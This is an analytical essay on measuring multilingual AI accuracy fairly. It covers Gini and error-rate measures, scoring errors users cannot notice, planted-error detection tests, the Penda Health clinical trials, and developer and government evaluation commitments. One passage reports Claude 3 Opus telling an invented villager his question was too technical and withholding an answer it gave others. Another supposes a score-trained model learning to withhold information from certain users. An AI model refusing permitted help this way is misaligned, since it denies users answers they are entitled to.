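Inequality measures also depend on whether the tester counts right answers or wrong ones. For the five climate accuracies, the Gini coefficient is 0.02, which looks like near-perfect equality, but for the corresponding error rates it is 0.11. A low coefficient doesn't show that a model is accurate either, because halving its accuracy in every language would leave the coefficient for accuracy unchanged.

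Research on abstention also uses these measures. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* reports that its method lowered the Gini coefficient across languages by 12.9%. However, even if a model decides when to abstain equally well in every language, users who notice far fewer of the remaining errors are less safe.

Later work has proposed other standards. *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) calls a model fair if each language reaches the performance that is realistic given its available resources. This is a sensible way to judge a developer's effort but less useful for judging risk, because a wrong dose harms the patient just as much when the developer could not have prevented it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a sufficientarian criterion, under which every group should be above some minimum.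 If the minimum were 80% accuracy, only Swahili would fail among the five languages. A service could use this rule to decide where to launch.

The simplest method is to average over all languages, and two large recent tests use it. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (2025) does so by default, though visitors to its website can select the languages they care about. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) gives equal weight to 91 languages, 32 of them African.

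### Counting the errors that users do not notice

None of these methods gives any weight to whether users can check an answer. Blasi and colleagues acknowledge that users of the same technology may not benefit equally from it, but their measure of demand depends only on the number of speakers.

A tester could account for users' ability to check answers by scoring models on the share of answers that are wrong and go unnoticed, (1 − accuracy) × (1 − *d*), where *d* is the probability that a user notices a wrong answer. The detection figures in this table are invented.

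| | English | Swahili | Swahili divided by English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 11.4% | 21.7% | 1.9 |
| Share of errors that users notice | 60% | 10% | |
| Unnoticed wrong answers | 4.6% | 19.5% | 4.3 |

When the score counts unnoticed errors, an extra point of accuracy removes 0.9 of them per 100 answers in Swahili and 0.4 in English, so it counts 2.25 times as much in Swahili. The Atkinson average with ε = 2 gave a ratio of only 1.3. The score based on unnoticed errors still gives each error the same weight in both languages. Whether an unnoticed error in Swahili should count for more is a separate moral question.

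Helping people check answers also improves the score. If Swahili users noticed 30% of errors instead of 10%, unnoticed errors would fall from 19.5% to 15.2%. The developer would have to raise the model's accuracy from 78.3% to 83.1% to achieve the same reduction.

The formula assumes that the assistant always answers. If it sometimes declines, the tester should replace (1 − accuracy) with the share of questions it answers wrongly, and also count the value of right answers so that declining everything doesn't earn a perfect score. The earlier thresholds used a value of 1 for a right answer, a loss of 0.2 for a noticed error and a loss of 4 for an unnoticed one. For users with no other source, those values make the assistant in the table worth 0.69 per question in English and almost exactly 0 in Swahili, even though 78% of its Swahili answers are right. If the loss from an unnoticed error is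 only 1, the assistant is worth 0.83 in English and 0.58 in Swahili.

Few wrong answers to climate questions could do that much harm, but some may still be serious. EconoTimes' *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies* (2026) cites UNESCO's point that climate change disproportionately affects the regions where speakers of some of the languages that models handle less well live. A farmer there may act on a wrong answer that a student elsewhere would only use in an essay.

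Language is also a poor guide to whether a user can check answers. Suppose half of the Swahili users have a supervisor to ask and notice 60% of errors, while the other half notice 10%. Unnoticed errors average 14.1% across all Swahili users, but 8.7% in the first group and 19.5% in the second. A tester should therefore calculate the measure for each group before combining the results.

### Measuring detection by planting errors

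Accuracy figures exist for many languages, but detection probabilities are much scarcer. A service could estimate them by planting errors in a training exercise for community health workers, since planting a wrong dose in a live service would be indefensible. The exercise would have 30 invented cases, each with an assistant's answer, and five of the answers would be wrong. The workers would use their own phones and whatever books or colleagues they normally have, then write down what they would do for each patient. The detection probability is the share of wrong answers they don't act on. The trainers would explain the errors at the end.

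The exercise needs right answers as well as wrong ones, because otherwise a worker who rejected every answer would appear to have a detection probability of 100%. If she rejects 30% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones, she is suspicious but can't tell them apart, and she misses good advice when she rejects right answers.

People are also more alert in a test than at work. The ASHAs in Rajasthan checked the bot's answers at first and gradually stopped, so an exercise in their first week would probably have overestimated how many errors they would catch later. Spreading a few planted errors over several months of practice cases would give a more realistic estimate, but it would take more training time.

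The planted errors should come from the assistant's real mistakes, in the users' own language, because errors invented by a researcher may be easier to spot. The estimate of how many errors users notice also goes out of date when the model changes. Suppose an assistant makes ten obvious errors and ten subtle ones, and users notice nine of the obvious errors and one of the subtle ones, or half overall. A new model then eliminates all the obvious errors. A tester who assumed that users still notice half would expect them to miss five of the remaining ten, but they would miss nine. As models improve, the errors that remain may well be the hardest to see, so a service would need to repeat the test after a major update.

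### How much of a difference is chance

Every score from a sample of questions is uncertain. If a model answers *N* questions with accuracy *p*, the usual 95% interval extends

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*)

in each direction. With 200 questions and 80% accuracy, this is about 5.5 points, so the model's true accuracy is probably somewhere between 74.5% and 85.5%. Halving the interval takes four times as many questions.

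Chance errors distort a worst-language score more than an average. Errors in different languages partly cancel out in an average, but the worst-language score picks out the language where chance lowered the result most. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 80% in each of 50 languages, and the tester asks 200 questions in each. The lowest score will typically be around 74% and the highest around 86%, so a headline could report a 12-point gap between languages that doesn't exist. With only five languages, the lowest score would typically be around 77%.

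*Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024) notes that standard statistical methods don't apply to a minimum in the same way as to an average, because a minimum depends on a single case while an average describes the expected user. A simple remedy is to test the lowest-scoring languages again with new questions and report only the second result. A language that scored low by chance will usually score closer to the rest the second time.

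In Romanou and colleagues' comparison, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average with all languages weighted equally, 79.7%, but another model scored higher in 36 of the 91 languages. The difference was statistically significant in only eight of those 36. A developer who switched models in all 36 might gain nothing in 28 of them. In the other eight, Gemini 3.5 Flash does seem to be the wrong choice.

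Adding more questions doesn't correct for a grader that is more generous in some languages than in others. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) tested eight automatic graders on matching answers in 23 languages and found a bias toward higher scores in lower-resource languages.

### One weighted score or separate results

A single score is useful because developers compete on it. If a leaderboard counted unnoticed errors, a company could raise its rank by making its assistant more accurate in the languages and settings where people catch the fewest mistakes. A single score also makes the tester choose weights openly.

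Readers can't recover the separate results from a combined score. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a February 2026 test of six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about the day's news, in six regions and languages. Many of the chatbots scored over 90% overall, which hid a shortfall that was mostly in Hindi. Each region had 350 questions, enough to estimate accuracy of around 90% to within about three percentage points either way.

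Most services also need separate results. A clinic in Tanzania that offers an assistant in Swahili has no use for a score weighted 55% toward English. For a service in Ireland, the separate language scores in *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) are more informative than any average. The strongest open-weight model in the paper scored 69.9 in Greek and 40.5 in Irish on a set of 14 games. Each score is the share of games the model completed multiplied by the quality of its play, so a model that often fails to finish can get the same score as one that plays badly. The paper therefore also lists the two parts separately.

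Even results by language can hide differences between countries that share a language. Blasi and colleagues found that question-answering systems were about 10% less useful to speakers of coastal Swahili in Tanzania than to Swahili speakers in Kenya. Romanou and colleagues found that asking about local facts in Spanish instead of English helped more than average for Costa Rica, Cuba and Bolivia, and less than average for Panama and Uruguay.

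Each group needs enough questions and enough users, which limits how far the results can be split. Ten languages, two levels of access to other sources and two levels of schooling make 40 groups. The tester can use the same questions for everyone who speaks a language, provided the assistant doesn't answer some users differently, but would have to measure detection in all 40 groups. A company could also advertise the results from whichever group made it look best. It would be more practical to choose a few groups in advance, such as Swahili-speaking health workers with and without a supervisor they can reach.

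For each group, the tester could publish the detection probability and the shares of right, wrong and declined answers, with intervals around them, so that anyone could calculate a total with their own weights. The tester should mark missing results in the table as "not tested" rather than zero, and state how many people the total leaves out.

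## The case for giving users who cannot check more weight, and the objections

A table that lists each group's results separately does not settle how much weight an error in each group should get. The argument for giving some errors more weight than others has four premises.

1. An error does more harm if the user acts on it than if she notices it first.
2. Some groups of users notice far fewer errors than others.
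3. Test scores influence what developers improve.
4. A score should count errors in proportion to the harm they do.

If all four premises are true, a score should count errors more when they reach people who seldom notice them. The first three premises are empirical. The fourth is a judgement about what tests are for, and a developer who only wants to measure how often a model is right can reject it. But that developer shouldn't then present the score as a measure of how safe the model is to rely on.

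### The evidence for each premise

The first premise is hard to deny for any single error. The wrong answer "five days" takes up a minute of the nurse's time in Dublin, but it leaves the child in the village with an incomplete treatment. The average difference in harm is much less certain, because many patients recover despite the wrong treatment and many wrong answers are about unimportant things.

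The evidence for the second premise is mostly indirect. None of the 18 ASHAs interviewed in Rajasthan reported noticing a wrong answer, although their bot had probably given some. But the researchers did not test how many planted errors the women would catch, or compare them with users better able to check answers.

The premise also depends on how many errors people notice, which may be fewer than they could find by checking. Suppose the health worker's group notices 10% of errors. If nurses with internet access notice 90%, an error does nine times as much harm on average in her group, assuming that noticed errors do no harm. If the nurses notice only 20%, because they rarely check, it does 1.1 times as much. The ASHAs gradually stopped checking, and few people open the links in an assistant's answer, so the true ratio could be closer to 1.1. Both groups would then be poorly protected from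 errors, and the case for unequal weights would be weaker.

The third premise is plausible, and OpenAI's proposal to penalise wrong answers depends on it. Developers publish their scores and compete for places on leaderboards, which shows that they care about scores but not that a new weight would change what they work on. A company may put more effort into languages with many paying customers, however the leaderboard weights them. The small gaps that leading models now show on translated exams don't prove the premise either, because general improvements in the models would probably have narrowed them anyway.

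### Harm and priority

The four premises don't imply that one person's health matters more than another's. A utilitarian, who wants the largest total benefit regardless of who receives it, could accept all four.

Prioritarians also claim that a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off the recipient is. If two children would lose equally from a shortened course of zinc, prioritarians think it more urgent to protect the one whose life is going worse. A utilitarian would also give that child more weight if the family had no money for a second treatment, but only because the harm would then be larger.

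The two arguments support giving extra weight to different people. A wealthy engineer on a ship with no signal can't check an answer about chest pain, so the argument from harm supports giving extra weight to errors in the answers she gets, while the argument from priority may not. The reverse is true of a poor man who lives next to a good clinic and asks there before he acts. The argument from priority also depends on whether "worse off" refers to a whole life or to the present, since the engineer has been fortunate overall but is in serious trouble now.

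Both arguments apply in the health worker's village, although the priority weight belongs to the sick child, who bears the harm, rather than to the health worker. A tester who accepts both should publish the two weights separately so that a reader who rejects the priority view can remove its weight. For example, if an error in the village does 2.25 times as much harm as one in Dublin and the tester applies a priority weight of 1.5, the error counts about 3.4 times as much. The 1.5 is the tester's choice, and people who hold the priority view can disagree widely about how large that weight should be.

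### Whether a flawed answer is better than none

Heavier penalties could deprive isolated users of an assistant that is sometimes wrong but still better than anything else they have. Testing this requires trials that track what happens to people. Some of the best evidence comes from Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and work without a doctor present. A tool called AI Consult uses a language model to check an officer's notes during the visit and warn of possible mistakes.

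*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier study with OpenAI, found that clinicians with an AI decision support tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, over 39,849 visits. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then examined whether patients did better. They randomly gave the tool, which ran on GPT-4o, to 52 of 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025.

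Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. This comparison is slightly misleading because the share of patients in each group varied from clinic to clinic. At one clinic 329 of 353 patients saw an officer with the tool, and at another only 90 of 675 did. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool led to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The difference was not statistically significant.

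Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits rated the diagnoses and treatment plans higher when the officer had the tool. But they were rating written records, and a tool that prompts officers to write fuller notes could raise the ratings without improving care as much. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear improvement in how officers prescribed antibiotics for fever or treated malnourished children.

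The trial could have missed benefits. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her catch a sign of a heart defect in an infant that she would have missed "on any other day". A specialist confirmed the defect. Such cases are rare, and simulations cited by Agweyu and colleagues suggest that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in deaths and hospital stays. Two weeks is also too short to measure some harms. Stopping zinc early, for example, mainly raises a child's risk of diarrhoea in the following months.

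The two studies suggest that preventing an error often makes little difference to a patient's health in the short run. If so, the average unnoticed error does less harm than it might seem, and testers should be wary of giving very large weights to users who cannot check.

Neither study shows how useful an assistant is to someone who has no other source. The patients in the comparison group still saw a trained clinician, at a company that regularly audits its clinics, whereas the health worker would otherwise rely on her memory. Agweyu and colleagues think the tool might help more in places with less support. That is plausible, but such places would also have fewer people to catch its mistakes.

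Even trained clinicians had trouble deciding when to follow the tool. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its most serious warnings and rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. They also judged that the officer had been wrong to follow, partly follow or ignore the warning in 716 cases. Since only 82 warnings were not rated safe and appropriate, at least 634 of these cases involved good advice, which the officers had presumably ignored or followed only in part. So the larger problem in these clinics was that officers rejected good advice, and a score that counts only the errors people act on would miss it.

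The evidence from farming is more limited. The survey of the AIEP services measured whether farmers liked the advice, and the tests of FarmerChat had not yet produced official results.

The objection is a good reason not to weight errors alone. A user with no fallback loses more from a wrong answer, but she also gains more from a right one. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and the nurse's manual is worth half that to her. A correct answer from the assistant then adds 0.5 for the nurse and 1 for the health worker, who has no fallback. A score that gives extra weight to both right and wrong answers for such users wouldn't push developers to make assistants withhold answers. It would also fit the earlier result that isolated users should get answers more readily when errors are mild.

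### Refusing or withdrawing a language

A developer could also raise a weighted score by no longer serving the users for whom errors are penalized most. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in each of two languages and gets 90 right in English and 75 in Swahili. A right answer earns 1 point, and an error loses 1 point in English and 2 in Swahili. The table shows the score in each language for four options open to the developer.

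| Developer's choice | English | Swahili | Gap | Average of languages offered | Average of both languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 80 | 25 | 55 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| Withdraw Swahili | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| Decline the 40 most doubtful Swahili questions | 80 | 45 | 35 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Let English get worse | 40 | 25 | 15 | 32.5 | 32.5 |

In the third row, the model would have got half of the questions it declined right. In the fourth, its English results have fallen to 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones.

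If the tester averages only over the languages a developer offers, the developer scores best by withdrawing Swahili. If a missing language scores zero, withdrawing it scores worse than answering everything, and declining the doubtful questions scores best. To do that, a model must be able to tell which of its answers are doubtful, and models tend to be worse at this outside English.

The size of the weight matters too. If the test deducted 4 points for each Swahili error instead of 2, an assistant that answered everything would score −25 in Swahili, and withdrawing the language would raise its average across both languages from 27.5 to 40. If 4 accurately reflects the harm, Swahili speakers are better off with no answers than with all of them. But if the tester chose a high number as a precaution, withdrawing Swahili takes away help its speakers needed.

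The fourth row is an example of levelling down. If inequality is bad in itself, making the better-off worse off is an improvement in one respect, even when nobody benefits. Here the gap shrinks from 55 points to 15, although no answer in Swahili gets better. Some egalitarians reply that equality is only one value among several, so levelling down still makes things worse overall. Parfit (2012) rejects this defence because he thinks a theory's claims about what makes an outcome better in one respect must also be plausible. Larry Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist the objection.

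A tester doesn't have to settle this dispute if errors are weighted by harm or priority, because every additional English error then lowers the score. Letting English get worse can raise the score only if the score rewards a smaller gap. Withdrawing Swahili is a different failure, since it hurts the group that was already doing worse.

A minimum score gives developers a stronger incentive to drop a language than a weight does. If the minimum were 80%, a developer whose model scored 78% in Swahili could comply by improving the model or, more quickly, by dropping the language. How developers would respond in practice is unknown.

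### Language as a stand-in for being unable to check

A user's language is easy to record and predicts fairly well how often a model is wrong. It is a much weaker predictor of whether she can catch the errors, which depends mostly on her setting.

Weighting users by language could miss most of the people it is supposed to protect. Suppose an assistant has 900 users who write in English and 100 who write in Swahili, and that 10% of the first group and 60% of the second can't check its answers. Swahili users are six times as likely to be unable to check, yet 90 of the 150 people who can't check write in English. Doubling the weight on Swahili users would not help those 90, and it would give extra weight to 40 Swahili users who can check.

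These numbers are invented, but callers in Viamo's pilot in Zambia really did have few other sources of information and had to use English. If nobody has measured how many errors each group notices, weighting by language may still be better than not weighting at all, as long as the tester calls the weight a rough guess.

### Caution and paternalism

Treating some adults more cautiously than others for their own good can be insulting. When Claude 3 Opus told an invented villager that a question was too technical for him, it withheld an answer it had given correctly to other people.

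Giving users who cannot check answers more weight in a test doesn't require an assistant to treat them differently. It can lead the developer to put more effort into improving the accuracy of answers in Swahili about childhood illness, for example, which would help every Swahili speaker. But a model trained to do well on the score may learn to recognise these users and withhold information from them, so a tester should still ask the same questions on behalf of different users.

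The charge of paternalism is also weaker when the user is deciding for someone else. When a user asks about a child's dose, caution protects the child, who has no say in whether to take the risk.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's published principles for its models, says reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. The health worker might well endorse relying on an assistant when the nurse doesn't answer the phone. But she can't reflect on this properly without knowing how often the assistant is wrong about such questions in Swahili. That is a reason to tell her the error rate in words she understands and let her decide, rather than take the decision away from her by refusing to answer.

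### Who should set the weights

A tester in California is not in a good position to judge how much harm a wrong answer does in a Tanzanian village. People who live or work there know which questions come up, who else can answer them, and how long the nurse takes to reply.

Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, argue that users who cannot check answers should be involved at every stage. They describe Samiksha, a set of tests that Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project developed with the help of ASHAs, who supplied the terms people actually use and told the developers how long they wanted answers to be. They also point out that a health test translated from English may leave out questions about tuberculosis, which is far more common in India than in most Western countries. Giving these users more weight would not correct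 for questions missing from the test.

The people who help write a test could also decide how much each error counts, although that is a different task. They might disagree with each other. An ASHA who is embarrassed to ask a doctor may want the assistant to answer freely, while her patients might prefer that she ask the doctor. Companies that run services also know their users well, but they have an interest in choosing weights that make their own service look good. Bhatia and colleagues want evaluators who are independent of AI companies, and that independence would also be useful in setting the weights.

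Local weights also have little influence on a developer who serves hundreds of millions of people and looks at one global leaderboard. The leaderboard could publish a default weight along with the separate results, and each clinic or ministry could replace the default with its own.

### What institutions ask for

Developers' published principles cover honesty and reliance, but they address users' access to other sources unevenly. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells models to give information on medical, legal and financial questions without the kind of definitive advice that a licensed professional should give, and to recommend seeing a professional where appropriate. In one example, about a user who gets dizzy on standing up, a good reply explains the likely cause and when to see a doctor, while a bare diagnosis breaks the rules. OpenAI adds that users shouldn't rely solely on the model's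 response in such situations. This is sensible advice for someone with a doctor, but the health worker cannot follow it tonight.

Anthropic asks its models to convey neither more nor less confidence than they have, and to acknowledge when they don't know. It also warns that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. It lists the vulnerability of the people involved among the factors that should affect how much weight a model gives to a possible harm. This comes close to the argument from harm, but it guides how a model responds and doesn't tell a tester how to score the response. The company also wants its models to foster independent thinking over reliance, which is harder when the user has nothing else to consult.

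At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, AI companies voluntarily committed to strengthening multilingual evaluation. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026), the commitment involves developing test data and expertise for under-represented languages but leaves the choice of methods open. In *The Big Picture*, The Asia Group expects companies to report their progress through existing channels, such as the Hiroshima AI Process. Bhatia and colleagues call the commitment a massive step forward but worry that it could become a box-ticking exercise.

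UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI asks governments and developers to consider the needs of different language groups, but only in general terms. The climate report that UNESCO presented with University College London is more specific, since it compares how accurate models are in different languages.

National AI safety institutes have gone furthest in testing languages side by side. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that Singapore led with institutes and government offices from seven other countries and the European Union. In *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*, Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) attributes the test to a concern that training and testing centred on English may leave gaps in other languages' safeguards.

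The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts concerned privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, other crime and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. On average, people judged 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Scores were generally slightly lower in other languages than in English, but on privacy English scored about 8 points below the best language for one model and about 14 points below it for the other.

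Factual accuracy wasn't one of the categories, so a fluent, harmless reply with the wrong number of days for zinc wouldn't have counted as a failure. But the reviewers noted that invented or meaningless replies were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. Their judgements also differed from those of a language-model grader on 18.9% of responses in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. A minimum score that relied on such a grader could pass or fail a language because of the grader's mistakes.

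None of these principles, commitments or tests appears to set weights or minimum scores by language. Vij and colleagues recommend that developers test their models in the languages of the countries where they offer them, especially the languages they officially support. One of the two models they tested listed only English as officially supported but could respond in other languages. If a minimum score applied only to supported languages, a developer could avoid it for Swahili by leaving Swahili off the list, while people continued to use the model in that language.
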